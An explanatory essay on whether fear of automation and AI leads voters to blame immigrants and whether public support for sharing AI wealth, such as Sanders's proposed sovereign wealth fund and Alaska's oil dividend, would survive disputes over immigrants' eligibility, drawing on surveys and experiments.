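*Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties* (Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg, 2021) reviewed 20 studies from European countries. In a simple average, a rise of one percentage point in the local share of immigrants increased the vote for anti-immigration parties by 0.57 percentage points. But the least precise studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some small or null results went unpublished. Correcting for this brought the average effect close to zero. The effect still varied widely from place to place, so local immigration may matter a good deal in some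 places.

Cools and colleagues point out that many voters may care more about immigration to the country than to their own town. A pensioner in a village with no refugees can vote for an anti-immigration party because of what she has seen on television. The policy-bundle effect could then reduce redistribution nationally, even if the villages with the most refugees vote the same way as the rest.

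Budgets can also change when average opinion does not. The cities Tabellini studied cut spending and elected more conservative politicians, but nobody polled their residents, so the cuts may have come from changed views about public services or from votes against immigration. Elsner and Concannon conclude in their review that immigration tends to lower taxes and spending, by amounts that depend heavily on the setting.

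The effect on policy also depends on whose opinion changes. If the Swedish finding is right, high earners turned against benefits while blue-collar workers did not. Where policy follows the affluent, as Gilens found in the United States, a government could cut benefits after an inflow of refugees even if the median voter's views on redistribution have not changed.

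## Whom voters blame when machines replace workers

The compensation effect implies that a worker who thinks AI may take her job should want more redistribution as insurance. But she could also blame immigrants or foreign competitors for losses that machines cause, and ask for closed borders instead of benefits. Political scientists call this blame misattribution.

Such a mistake can cost her money even if she has nothing against people on benefits. Suppose she earns 45,000 where the mean income is 60,000, and there is a 30% chance that she will lose her job to a machine and have to take one that pays 20,000. Her expected income is 37,500, so she wants a tax rate of 37.5%. A politician then persuades her that immigrants are the real threat and that closing the border would cut the risk to 10%. She now expects 42,500 and wants a tax rate of 29.2%. If she gets that rate and loses her job to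 a machine anyway, she ends up with about 1,700 a year less than she would have at 37.5%.

Most of the research on displaced blame predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. It concerns industrial robots, computers and automation in general.

### Workers at risk from automation

Americans used to rarely bring up automation. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Donald Trump seldom mentioned it either. By April 2020, he had used the words "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29 tweets and "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528, according to *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021).

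The 2016 survey also asked people to describe their jobs, so researchers can match about 2,650 workers with an estimate of how easily computers could take over their occupation. Workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free-trade agreements. The pattern held even among people with similar education, incomes, party loyalties and feelings about other ethnic groups.

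The pattern also held among workers such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, who face almost no competition from imports, so their opposition to trade looks like misplaced blame. The evidence is weaker on immigration, because restaurant servers may well compete with immigrants for work. The survey also did not ask whom people blamed. Workers whose jobs had already become highly automated were no more hostile to immigration than others and were more favourable to trade, perhaps because those who had kept such jobs had gained from the machines.

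*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, found a similar link in far more data, from 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In seven of the studies, which used existing American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. Other studies in the article linked the worry to support for stricter immigration policy. Part of the explanation was that people who worried about automation tended to see immigrants as a threat to both their material interests and their values.

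In the last of the 12 studies, an experiment about layoffs, automation led to more discrimination against immigrants. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. But people can discriminate against immigrants in layoffs and still want the state to support everyone who loses a job.

Automation can affect policy more directly through votes. Between 1993 and 2016, the adoption of industrial robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties across 14 western European countries. Automation could therefore reduce redistribution through the policy-bundle effect.

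### What people want after learning about automation

In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) had participants read that technology displaces workers. Republicans then became more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to support higher tariffs, but participants remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself. Wu argues that Americans like technology even when they fear for their jobs, so they try to protect workers by penalising a group they already regard as unwelcome.

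In three studies, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, told people about the jobs that automation might destroy. Their views on immigration and trade did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*. They also did not become more supportive of retraining.

Zhang's result counts against two opposite theories. If people opposed immigration because they did not know about automation, learning the facts should have softened their views, and if fear of automation turns people against immigrants, learning the facts should have hardened them. But both effects may have occurred in different people and cancelled out. Wu's experiment suggests that averaging across both parties can also dilute an effect, as when Republicans react on immigration and Democrats react on tariffs.

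Information that was more personal did change opinions about redistribution. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in spring 2022. It asked participants how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the participants then learned the average guess of people in their occupation, which was bad news for some and good news for others.

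People who learned that their risk was at least 50 percentage points higher than they had guessed wanted an average income tax about four points higher. The basic income they favoured roughly doubled, and they rated themselves nine points more likely to join a union. They did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation. Good news had no clear effect on the taxes people wanted.

Errors as large as 50 points were uncommon. For someone whose guess was 20 points too low, the results imply that overall support for redistribution would rise by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The figures people saw were other workers' guesses, although half of those people were told that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford.

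Golin and Rauh's results probably differ from Zhang's because Golin and Rauh told people about their own occupation. They cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's beliefs about automation in general, but not their views of their own jobs or their policy preferences. This fits the older finding that people follow their material self-interest mainly when they have a clear stake.

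However, Golin and Rauh did not ask about immigration or trade, so their participants might have wanted both higher taxes and fewer immigrants. A British experiment by Karen Jeffrey, which *Automation versus openness* describes, suggests that people can react in both ways. Statements about inequality and the harm from automation raised support for measures such as unemployment benefits and a basic income. Among people in low-income households, they also raised support for measures such as limits on immigration. Blaming immigration or trade instead of automation therefore does not necessarily reduce demand for redistribution, but it may push voters towards parties that offer such limits without redistribution.

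### When voters know what caused the layoffs

Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that ignorance explains why voters turn against trade instead of machines. They assume that many people want their country to be self-sufficient. Moving jobs abroad also makes the country more dependent on imports, so these voters have two reasons to support a tariff. If an American company replaces workers with American machines, people lose jobs but a national industry gains. Limits on automation would hurt that industry, so a nationalist may prefer to pay benefits to the workers.

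They tested this in autumn 2020 with 3,154 Americans. Each participant read one of four versions of a news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan, which gave different causes for the layoffs. Participants then rated their agreement with higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars and limits on automation, each from 0 to 100. The table shows each policy's share of each group's total support, as estimated for people surveyed in October.

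| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines developed by American firms | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Machines developed by foreign firms | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another American state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

Benefits drew their largest share of support when the machines were American. When the machines were foreign, support shifted towards limits on automation, as Chaudoin and Mangini predicted.

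These shifts are small, though. Offshoring also raised total support for the three policies by about 12 points out of 300 compared with American automation. Multiplying each total by the share for benefits gives support for benefits of roughly 71 out of 100 after American automation and 70 after offshoring. So people wanted nearly the same benefits in both cases, but more protection when the jobs had gone abroad.

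Chaudoin and Mangini argue that misplaced blame cannot fully explain the different reactions, because the article stated the cause of the layoffs. But only 63% of participants could identify the cause at the end of the survey, so some were still confused despite the clear explanation. An early look at participants' answers to a question about limits on immigration showed no large effects.

*Automation versus openness* reports a similar contrast from experiments in Spain. People were more likely to want the government to stop a company from replacing its staff with foreign workers than with robots, but the cause of the job losses did not affect how much redistribution they wanted. In a second experiment, participants chose which of two unemployed people should receive a payment similar to a basic income. They regarded a worker who had lost a job to technology as no more deserving than one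 who had lost it to offshoring or bad management.

Politicians who promise to protect workers from machines start at a disadvantage. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches promising protection from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some candidates used populist language, some added hostility to ethnic out-groups, and some did neither. Support for protection was lowest when technology was the threat. Workers who felt vulnerable to technology responded well to every kind of message, so a candidate could win them over without attacking an out-group.

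### Opinion since the arrival of generative AI

Fear of automation used to be strongest among less educated workers. In Golin and Rauh's survey, people who had not finished high school put their risk of losing a job at 56% on average, compared with 32% for college graduates. The OECD's 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries specifically about AI. About 35% thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years, and this share differed little by level of education.

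The table shows support for four responses to technological job loss in that survey, after adjustment for income, education, age and other characteristics.

| Policy | People who expected AI to take their job | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half |
| Adult training | about 53% | more than 60% |

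Unexpectedly, respondents who thought that many people receive benefits they do not deserve were more likely than others to favour a robot tax, which is a charge on companies that replace workers with machines. They were less likely to favour a basic income or higher unemployment benefits. They objected to paying recipients rather than to taxing machines. This leaves open whether they would still support the tax if the revenue went to people they regard as undeserving.

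These comparisons cover only economic policies, so they cannot rule out that fear of AI also raises hostility to immigrants. Voting intentions offer a partial check. In a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, workers who thought AI more likely to replace them were no more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party (Jacobs 2026, *What is Work For?*). In Britain, some of these workers placed themselves further to the left on economics, mainly those who valued their job for its social side or for status.

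This differs from the European experience with robots, but it is a correlation in a single survey. Google DeepMind, one of Jacobs's employers, supported the survey. Many workers who expected AI to replace them did not expect it to harm their industry. Among those who valued their job mainly for its purpose, community or status, roughly half expected AI to improve the availability of work in their industry, which gave them little reason to blame anyone yet.

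How people vote may also depend on whether they see automation as a threat to themselves or to workers as a whole. In Ireland, Borwein and co-authors found that people who saw automation as a collective threat were more likely to vote for the populist left, but those who felt personally threatened were not.

Americans and Canadians still seem to prefer AI to offshoring. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 of them to judge scenarios that combined different changes in jobs and prices. The preference for AI was clearest among Democrats. Participants cared about prices at least as much as jobs, so cheaper goods and services could weaken a backlash even if many people lost work. Northeastern University reports that retraining was by far participants' most popular remedy for job losses from AI and had support across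 party lines. The OECD figures suggest that retraining appeals less to the workers who expect to need it.

The same researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expect to win and lose from AI. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that a significant part of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Beliefs about AI already followed party lines, which would make them easier for politicians to exploit.

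### Messages that changed opinions but not behaviour

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could mobilise voters over AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among the about 30% of participants who read no political message before answering, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

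The others read a statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician. In one version, the politician promised growth and new jobs. In another, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A third version mixed the two. Participants then chose policies and said whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

| Statement | Change in demand for political intervention | Change in willingness to sign any petition |
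|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

The warning made people want more intervention but did not make them more willing to act. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later and could no longer detect any effect on their policy views.

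The statements' effect on support for redistribution is less clear. Battiston and colleagues write in their discussion that demand for it did not rise, but their results show a small rise after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Their definition of redistribution also combines a basic income and unemployment benefits with minimum wages and lower taxes on labour. None of the nine policies they offered participants limited immigration, so the experiment could not detect blame shifted onto immigrants.

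They also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, in which workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh had found that personal information increased support for higher taxes and a basic income, but this experiment weakens the case that a personal threat from AI will lead people to demand a larger welfare state. They might demand restrictions on AI instead. If those restrictions failed to save their jobs, they would face the same problem as the voter in the first example, who relied on a closed border.

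### How parties talk about AI and work

Workers may not connect AI with immigration unless a politician makes the connection for them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work, and checked its decisions against those of human coders. Only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, concerned the effects of AI on work.

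The share of speeches about AI that mentioned work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026. The proposals, however, had little to do with redistribution:

- 55.2% concerned investment in AI or help with adopting it;
- 21.8% concerned regulation or restrictions;
- 20.6% concerned training;
- 2.3% concerned compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income.

Robot taxes count as restrictions in this classification, so the last figure leaves out one way of taxing the gains from AI. Even so, politicians rarely discussed support for people who lose their jobs, and most of those who did were on the left.

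About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI's effects described AI as a threat to workers. Among those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% described it as an opportunity and about a third as a threat (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but proposed investment more often than restrictions. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same type.

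The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is surprising, since research has repeatedly found more support for these parties among workers exposed to automation. Chueri and Törnberg note that these parties have an incentive to present insecurity about AI as a story of national decline, treacherous elites and immigration. In parliament, however, the parties spoke about competitiveness and the risk of falling behind other countries, much as conservatives did.

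Chueri and Törnberg did not count references to immigration, so some politicians may have made the connection, but not often enough for it to stand out when the researchers grouped the threats by topic. Just over half of that material was about lost jobs and incomes, and the rest was about control of workers, skills gaps and falling behind in AI. Politicians may also speak more mildly in parliament than at rallies or online.

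A party could also link AI to immigration by welcoming AI as a replacement for immigrant labour. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues raised that possibility in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024). Many of the speeches that described AI as an opportunity praised its effects on productivity, jobs and labour shortages. A voter who wants fewer immigrants might then support AI companies in the hope that machines will fill the vacancies, and might oppose a tax that she thinks would slow those companies down. Hostility to an out-group would then protect AI wealth, even though nobody blamed immigrants for the effects of AI.

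### Why AI may attract different blame

Many voters can name several people who have become rich from AI, though few could name the owner of an industrial robot company. Workers angry about AI therefore have someone to blame besides immigrants. If voters see AI billionaires as the out-group, their hostility would target the people who pay the tax rather than those who receive the money, so it should raise support for redistribution instead of lowering it, as group hostility usually does. Supporters of California's billionaire tax tried this kind of appeal and lost, but 47% of voters backed them.

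None of the experiments on automation compared reactions to a named, wealthy owner with reactions to an anonymous machine, so they do not test this. There are also two reasons to doubt it. People use AI and may like its owners' products, much as Wu found that Americans liked technology they feared. If voters see AI as a contest between nations, they may also want to protect domestic companies from taxes, however rich the owners are.

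The nationality of the owners may therefore matter. To a German worker, an American AI company is both rich and foreign. Chaudoin and Mangini's theory implies that she would be more willing than an American to restrict the company, because doing so would not damage an industry her country leads. Battiston and colleagues found similar reactions in the United States, Germany and Italy, but their statements left out who owned the technology.

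AI also threatens people who are less likely to blame immigrants. Many of the educated workers who may lose work to it are progressive, and in Wu's experiment Democrats reacted to automation by asking for tariffs instead of limits on immigration. A programmer might still blame skilled immigrants or contractors abroad, whom she sees as direct competitors.

Job losses among well-paid workers could also have more influence on policy. In Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey, workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their risk of losing a job to automation at nearly 50%. If governments respond more to affluent people, as Gilens found in the United States, these workers may get help that factory workers did not. But they might use their influence to protect their own professions, which would do little for cleaners or shop assistants.

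The evidence so far suggests that AI may turn voters against immigrants, but will not necessarily do so. The older surveys consistently linked fear of automation with hostility to immigrants, but only some of the experiments found an effect. In the newer surveys, people who fear AI are more likely to support robot taxes and a basic income, and Jacobs found no shift towards right-wing or populist parties. However, these surveys mostly record what people expect. Someone who has been out of work for a year may be more receptive to a politician who offers someone to blame, and parties that now praise AI in parliament could change their message quickly if enough of their voters lost their jobs.

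## Would majorities for sharing AI wealth survive a dispute over who is eligible?

In June 2026, 69% of Americans in a national poll supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a fund owned by the public. The question did not specify which residents would count as the public. If opponents warn that immigrants will collect the money, some supporters may turn against the whole plan, which would be an anti-solidarity effect. Others may still want the money shared but ask Congress to leave immigrants out, which would be welfare chauvinism. The plan's future depends more on the size of each group than on the 69% support in the poll.

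### What the polls asked

The 69% figure comes from *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults conducted between 18 and 29 June by Verasight, a polling firm founded by academics. Verasight asked about proposed legislation that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random subset of respondents that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. Support in that subset was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans, compared with 59% among Republicans who did not see his name.

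If each version of the question went to half of the sample, the overall five-point fall could be due to chance. The 11-point fall among Republicans is probably real. Naming a senator was therefore enough to turn majority support among Republicans into minority support, without any mention of immigrants or race.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports an online survey of 6,594 people from 11 March 2026. Blue Rose works for Democrats, and part of its presentation tests which videos win votes for them. The table shows its results beside Verasight's. The party columns group respondents by party in Verasight's poll and by 2024 vote in Blue Rose's.

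| Position | All | Democrats or Harris voters | Independents or swing voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move half of AI companies' stock to a public fund (Verasight, Sanders not named) | 69% | 82% | 77% | 59% |
| Fund new jobs and basic benefits for displaced workers, even if this limits tech profits (Blue Rose) | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Make creating good-paying jobs the priority (Blue Rose) | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
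| Make direct income support the priority (Blue Rose) | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Pay for worker protection with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (Blue Rose) | 49% | 47% | 48% | 50% |

In the last row, 27% preferred the alternative, a tax on people with more than $50 million. Trump voters were as willing as Harris voters to choose the tax on AI companies.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked voters about a tax on AI companies and several uses for the money. Support was 59% if the tax paid for a basic income, 70% for more generous unemployment insurance, and 74% for either job training or job creation. Its announcement gave no breakdown by party.

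A third result looks much less encouraging. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults ticked the policies they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax on AI companies and data centres that paid a dividend "to all Americans" came first among seven options, but only 39.9% ticked it, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3%. People who left the box empty may still approve of the dividend, so 39.9% is the share who would ask for it. That share may matter more than approval when a well-funded opponent is lobbying the same politicians.

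### Jobs before cash

Blue Rose's respondents preferred jobs to income support by about three to one, while Data for Progress found a gap of only 15 points. Blue Rose made people choose a priority, whereas Data for Progress let them support both policies. Blue Rose's wording also favoured jobs, since one option promised "good-paying jobs" and the other had the government "give people money directly". Neither option was a strict job guarantee, which would require the state to employ anyone who asks.

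Another Blue Rose survey did ask about a guarantee. It asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that the most popular ownership option was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Even Trump voters favoured broad sharing over private ownership. But respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, except for those who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, who leaned more towards a basic income. The preference for guaranteed jobs is odd in this scenario, because many of them would presumably exist only to keep people occupied.

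Some politicians on the left and right favor alternatives to cash payments. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that often endorses Democrats, campaigned in 2026 on union jobs for people displaced by AI instead of a cash dividend, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Donald Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

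A job guarantee would also face a different dispute about eligibility than a dividend would. American employers are already allowed to hire only people with legal permission to work, so a job guarantee could use that rule, while a dividend would need a new one.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced his plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue as many new shares to the Treasury as it already had, which would give the public half of the company and halve existing owners' stakes. Companies with other businesses would first have to split off the AI part, so that the public would own a share of only that part.

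Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing.

The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the fund at $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million residents. Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, so the fund would not have to sell any shares. Private owners hold the other half of the shares and would receive the same dividends, so companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

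The legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The Democrats who then take control could reintroduce it, but to enact it they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

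The general idea of sharing AI wealth has support outside the left. Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in 2026, and Dario Amodei wrote that a permanent fall in demand for labour would probably require long-term income support, perhaps a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. None of them has endorsed a 50% transfer. Sanders also wants the public to use its votes to block harmful company decisions, a much larger demand than a share of the profits.

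### The case for paying everyone

The best-known argument for including the middle class in benefits comes from *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), by the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme. Giving all of a fixed budget to the poor helps them most, but voters decide how large the budget is, and people who receive nothing have little reason to enlarge it. The poorest fifth get 3% of national income if a country spends 15% and shares it equally, but only 2% if it spends 2% on them alone. Korpi and Palme found that, among eleven rich countries in the 1980s, those that targeted benefits most narrowly on the poor tended to redistribute least.

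A universal dividend might reduce the anti-solidarity effect for similar reasons. Everyone sees the payment arrive each year, so an attack on "recipients" is also an attack on the listener. Nobody has to prove that they are poor or looking for work, so there are fewer stories about cheats. The out-group's share of the money also falls. If immigrants are 30% of the poor and 15% of the population, they are 30% of the recipients of a benefit for the poor but 15% of the recipients of a dividend.

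The advantages of a universal dividend are mostly psychological. The median voter model already assumes that everyone receives an equal grant. A voter in that model who is hostile to a poor out-group still wants a lower tax, because the poor pay less tax and so gain the most overall. A universal dividend wins her over only if she stops taking into account what each person pays. She may well do so when the tax falls on AI companies and she never sees a bill.

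Korpi and Palme preferred a model that paid higher benefits to people who had earned more. They thought that better-off people would find a flat payment too small, buy private insurance and lose interest in the public system. An AI dividend of $1,020 is the kind of payment they doubted, although they were writing about pensions and sickness pay, for which people can buy a private substitute.

Later research has weakened the original finding. In *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013), Ive Marx, Lina Salanitri and Gerlinde Verbist used newer data from more countries and no longer found that targeting was associated with less redistribution. In *Paradoxes of Social Policy* (2015), David Brady and Amie Bostic found less poverty where benefits were more universal, as Korpi and Palme would expect. They also found that support for redistribution was lower where benefits were targeted at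 the poor, but no higher where benefits were universal. This last result suggests that paying everyone a dividend would not by itself make the public want more redistribution.

Many voters also dislike universality. Leire Rincón asked people in Spain to choose between benefits with different features, and found that payment to everyone was the most controversial part of a basic income, while the lack of conditions such as a duty to look for work was not controversial. Support rose when the plan limited eligibility or taxed the rich. Rincón García (2024) later argued in *Who’s in for no strings* that people who say they support a basic income would typically choose a means-tested benefit if they could. Voters object partly to paying people who do not need the money, and some of them object to a dividend for billionaires as well as one for new arrivals.

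### Citizens, residents and recent arrivals

Even a universal dividend must exclude some people, and the proposals differ on whom, often unintentionally, it seems. OpenAI would give a stake to "every citizen". Sam Altman, its chief executive, suggested in 2021 that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value each year for distribution to every adult American (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). Sanders's bill provides payments to "the American people" and, in the same sentence, a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States". Its summary promises the money to "everyone in America", but the bill leaves the details to Congress.

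Eligibility rules make less difference to most recipients than a campaign might suggest. The table shows the same $350 billion divided among different populations, with all figures rounded.

| Who shares the $350 billion | Number of people | Annual payment each |
|---|---|---|
| All US residents | 342 million | $1,020 |
| US citizens only | 318 million | $1,100 |
| Adult residents only | 268 million | $1,300 |
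| Everyone in the world | 8.2 billion | $43 |

A citizen gains about $80 a year if Congress excludes non-citizens but loses $1,020 if the argument over them defeats the plan. A purely selfish citizen would therefore prefer the restricted dividend, but she would accept the broader one and not let the difference decide her vote.

European surveys show that many people who support a basic income also want to restrict immigrants' access to welfare. In 2016 interviews reported in a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2022), half of basic income supporters in Germany wanted immigrants to work and pay taxes for a year before receiving welfare, and nearly a quarter would have made them wait for citizenship. In Hungary, fewer than 7% of supporters would have granted access after a year's residence alone. The question was about welfare in general, though, and someone who wants a waiting period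 may still vote for a plan without one.

The most relevant experiment also comes from Germany. In summer 2022, a team that included the political scientist Marius Busemeyer showed people descriptions of basic income schemes with randomly varied features. Support was highest for schemes that paid citizens and long-term foreign residents. The same respondents preferred generous and unconditional payments, so their preference for limiting eligibility was not simply a wish to spend less.

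Pew Research Center's *Trump and Harris Supporters Differ on Mass Deportations but Favor Border Security* found that most supporters of each candidate in 2024 thought immigrants in the country illegally should not be eligible for public assistance. A dividend for "everyone in America" would include these immigrants, and opponents could easily use that in advertisements against it.

No published experiment appears to have varied the nationality or race of the people who would receive an AI dividend. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a survey of 1,500 people on AI and redistribution. It varies what respondents learn about the technology and about who owns capital, but does not remind them of an out-group. A direct test would describe the same dividend to randomly assigned groups, changing only whether it goes to citizens, all legal residents, or everyone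 living in the country. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would require about 1,400 people per group.

### A dispute over relief cheques

The United States has already argued about immigrants' access to a nearly universal cash payment. In spring 2020, Congress approved pandemic payments of up to $1,200 for most adults. It excluded most citizens who filed a joint tax return with a spouse who had no Social Security number, which penalised many Americans for marrying an unauthorised immigrant. In December, Congress made those citizens eligible.

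The following February, the Senate voted 58 to 42 for an amendment against payments to unauthorised immigrants. Eight Democrats supported it, though it was not binding and most of those immigrants were already ineligible. A month later, Congress approved another $1,400 per person for most of the population. The dispute affected who received the money but did not stop the payments. Conditions for passing them were unusually favourable, since the government borrowed the money in an emergency and no taxpayer or company had an immediate tax rise to oppose.

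Congress would have wide legal freedom to decide who is eligible for an AI dividend. In Mathews v. Diaz (1976), the Supreme Court allowed it to deny part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to immigrants who had not been permanent residents for five years. States have much less freedom, as Alaska discovered.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska put part of its oil revenue into a public fund in 1976. Its governor, Jay Hammond, wanted to pay residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, partly so that they would defend the fund against politicians who wished to spend it. The legislature agreed in 1980. The oil boom had brought many newcomers to the state, and the first plan would give each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since 1959 would receive $1,050, and someone who had completed one year would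 receive $50.

Ron and Patricia Zobel, lawyers who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The state argued that the plan encouraged people to stay, gave residents a reason to want the fund managed carefully, and rewarded them for past contributions to Alaska. In Zobel v. Williams (1982), the Supreme Court ruled for the Zobels by eight votes to one. The justices saw no reason why the first two aims required paying people more for years they had lived in Alaska before the plan existed. They held that the third was not a legitimate aim for a state, because the same reasoning could let it ration schools or other services by length of residence and divide citizens into permanent classes.

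Alaska then used a backup plan and paid $1,000 to everyone who had lived there for at least six months. Applicants must now normally have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay. Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can qualify. Unauthorised immigrants cannot, nor can anyone sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the qualifying year.

The equal dividend that advocates now admire was the Alaska legislature's second choice. Legislators first favoured long-standing residents over recent arrivals from other American states, who mostly shared their language and nationality. A court removed that option, and no Alaskan majority has had to decide whether newcomers deserve an equal share. Congress could face the same argument about contribution without a court to settle it. The justification for the fund in Sanders's bill is that companies trained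 their models on people's books, code and conversations. An immigrant who arrived last year may have contributed more of that material, while living abroad, than a lifelong citizen.

Once everyone received the dividend, it became very hard to attack openly. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But oil revenue later fell, and Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's highest court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the money annually, regardless of the formula in the law. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, but could not persuade legislators to pay it regularly.

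The findings in Sanders's bill list Alaska's recent dividends: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first dividend. Alaskans have mostly fought over the size of the dividend and how much to spend on schools and other services instead. Their experience suggests that a universal payment can survive for decades in a state with large ethnic minorities, but also that legislators can shrink it without excluding anyone. The AI fund would have the same weakness, because Congress would decide each year how much to pay and could spend the whole amount on something else.

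Alaska's source of money makes it a favourable case, because oil companies can't take the oil elsewhere and most residents never thought of the royalties as their own taxes. But AI companies can move some of their business, and tens of millions of Americans own a little stock in them through retirement accounts.

### People in other countries

The bill's findings include the claim that AI wealth "must benefit humanity", but it provides no payments outside the United States. Split among everyone alive, the $350 billion would come to $43 per person a year, a modest amount for an American but a meaningful one for someone living on $2 a day.

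Countries without large AI companies may have little AI income to share, which is a harder problem than deciding whom to pay. Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model of AI and inequality. If foreigners own the AI that a country uses, part of the income leaves before the government can share it. Inequality among the country's residents is the same whether that money goes to a foreign shareholder or to an AI that controls its own earnings. A Polish majority could agree on a dividend and still have little to distribute, while an American fund would pay Americans partly out of what Polish customers spend on AI.

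No survey seems to have asked voters in a rich country whether they would share AI profits with people abroad. The nearest evidence concerns climate policy. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked about a worldwide charge on carbon emissions that would fund an equal cash transfer to every human being. About three-quarters of Europeans and a little more than half of Americans supported it, although the typical person in their countries would lose money. This surprisingly generous response counts against the assumption that voters care only about their compatriots. But no politician was then running advertisements about the cost, and a charge on pollution gives people a reason to pay foreigners that AI profits may not.

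### How far could support fall?

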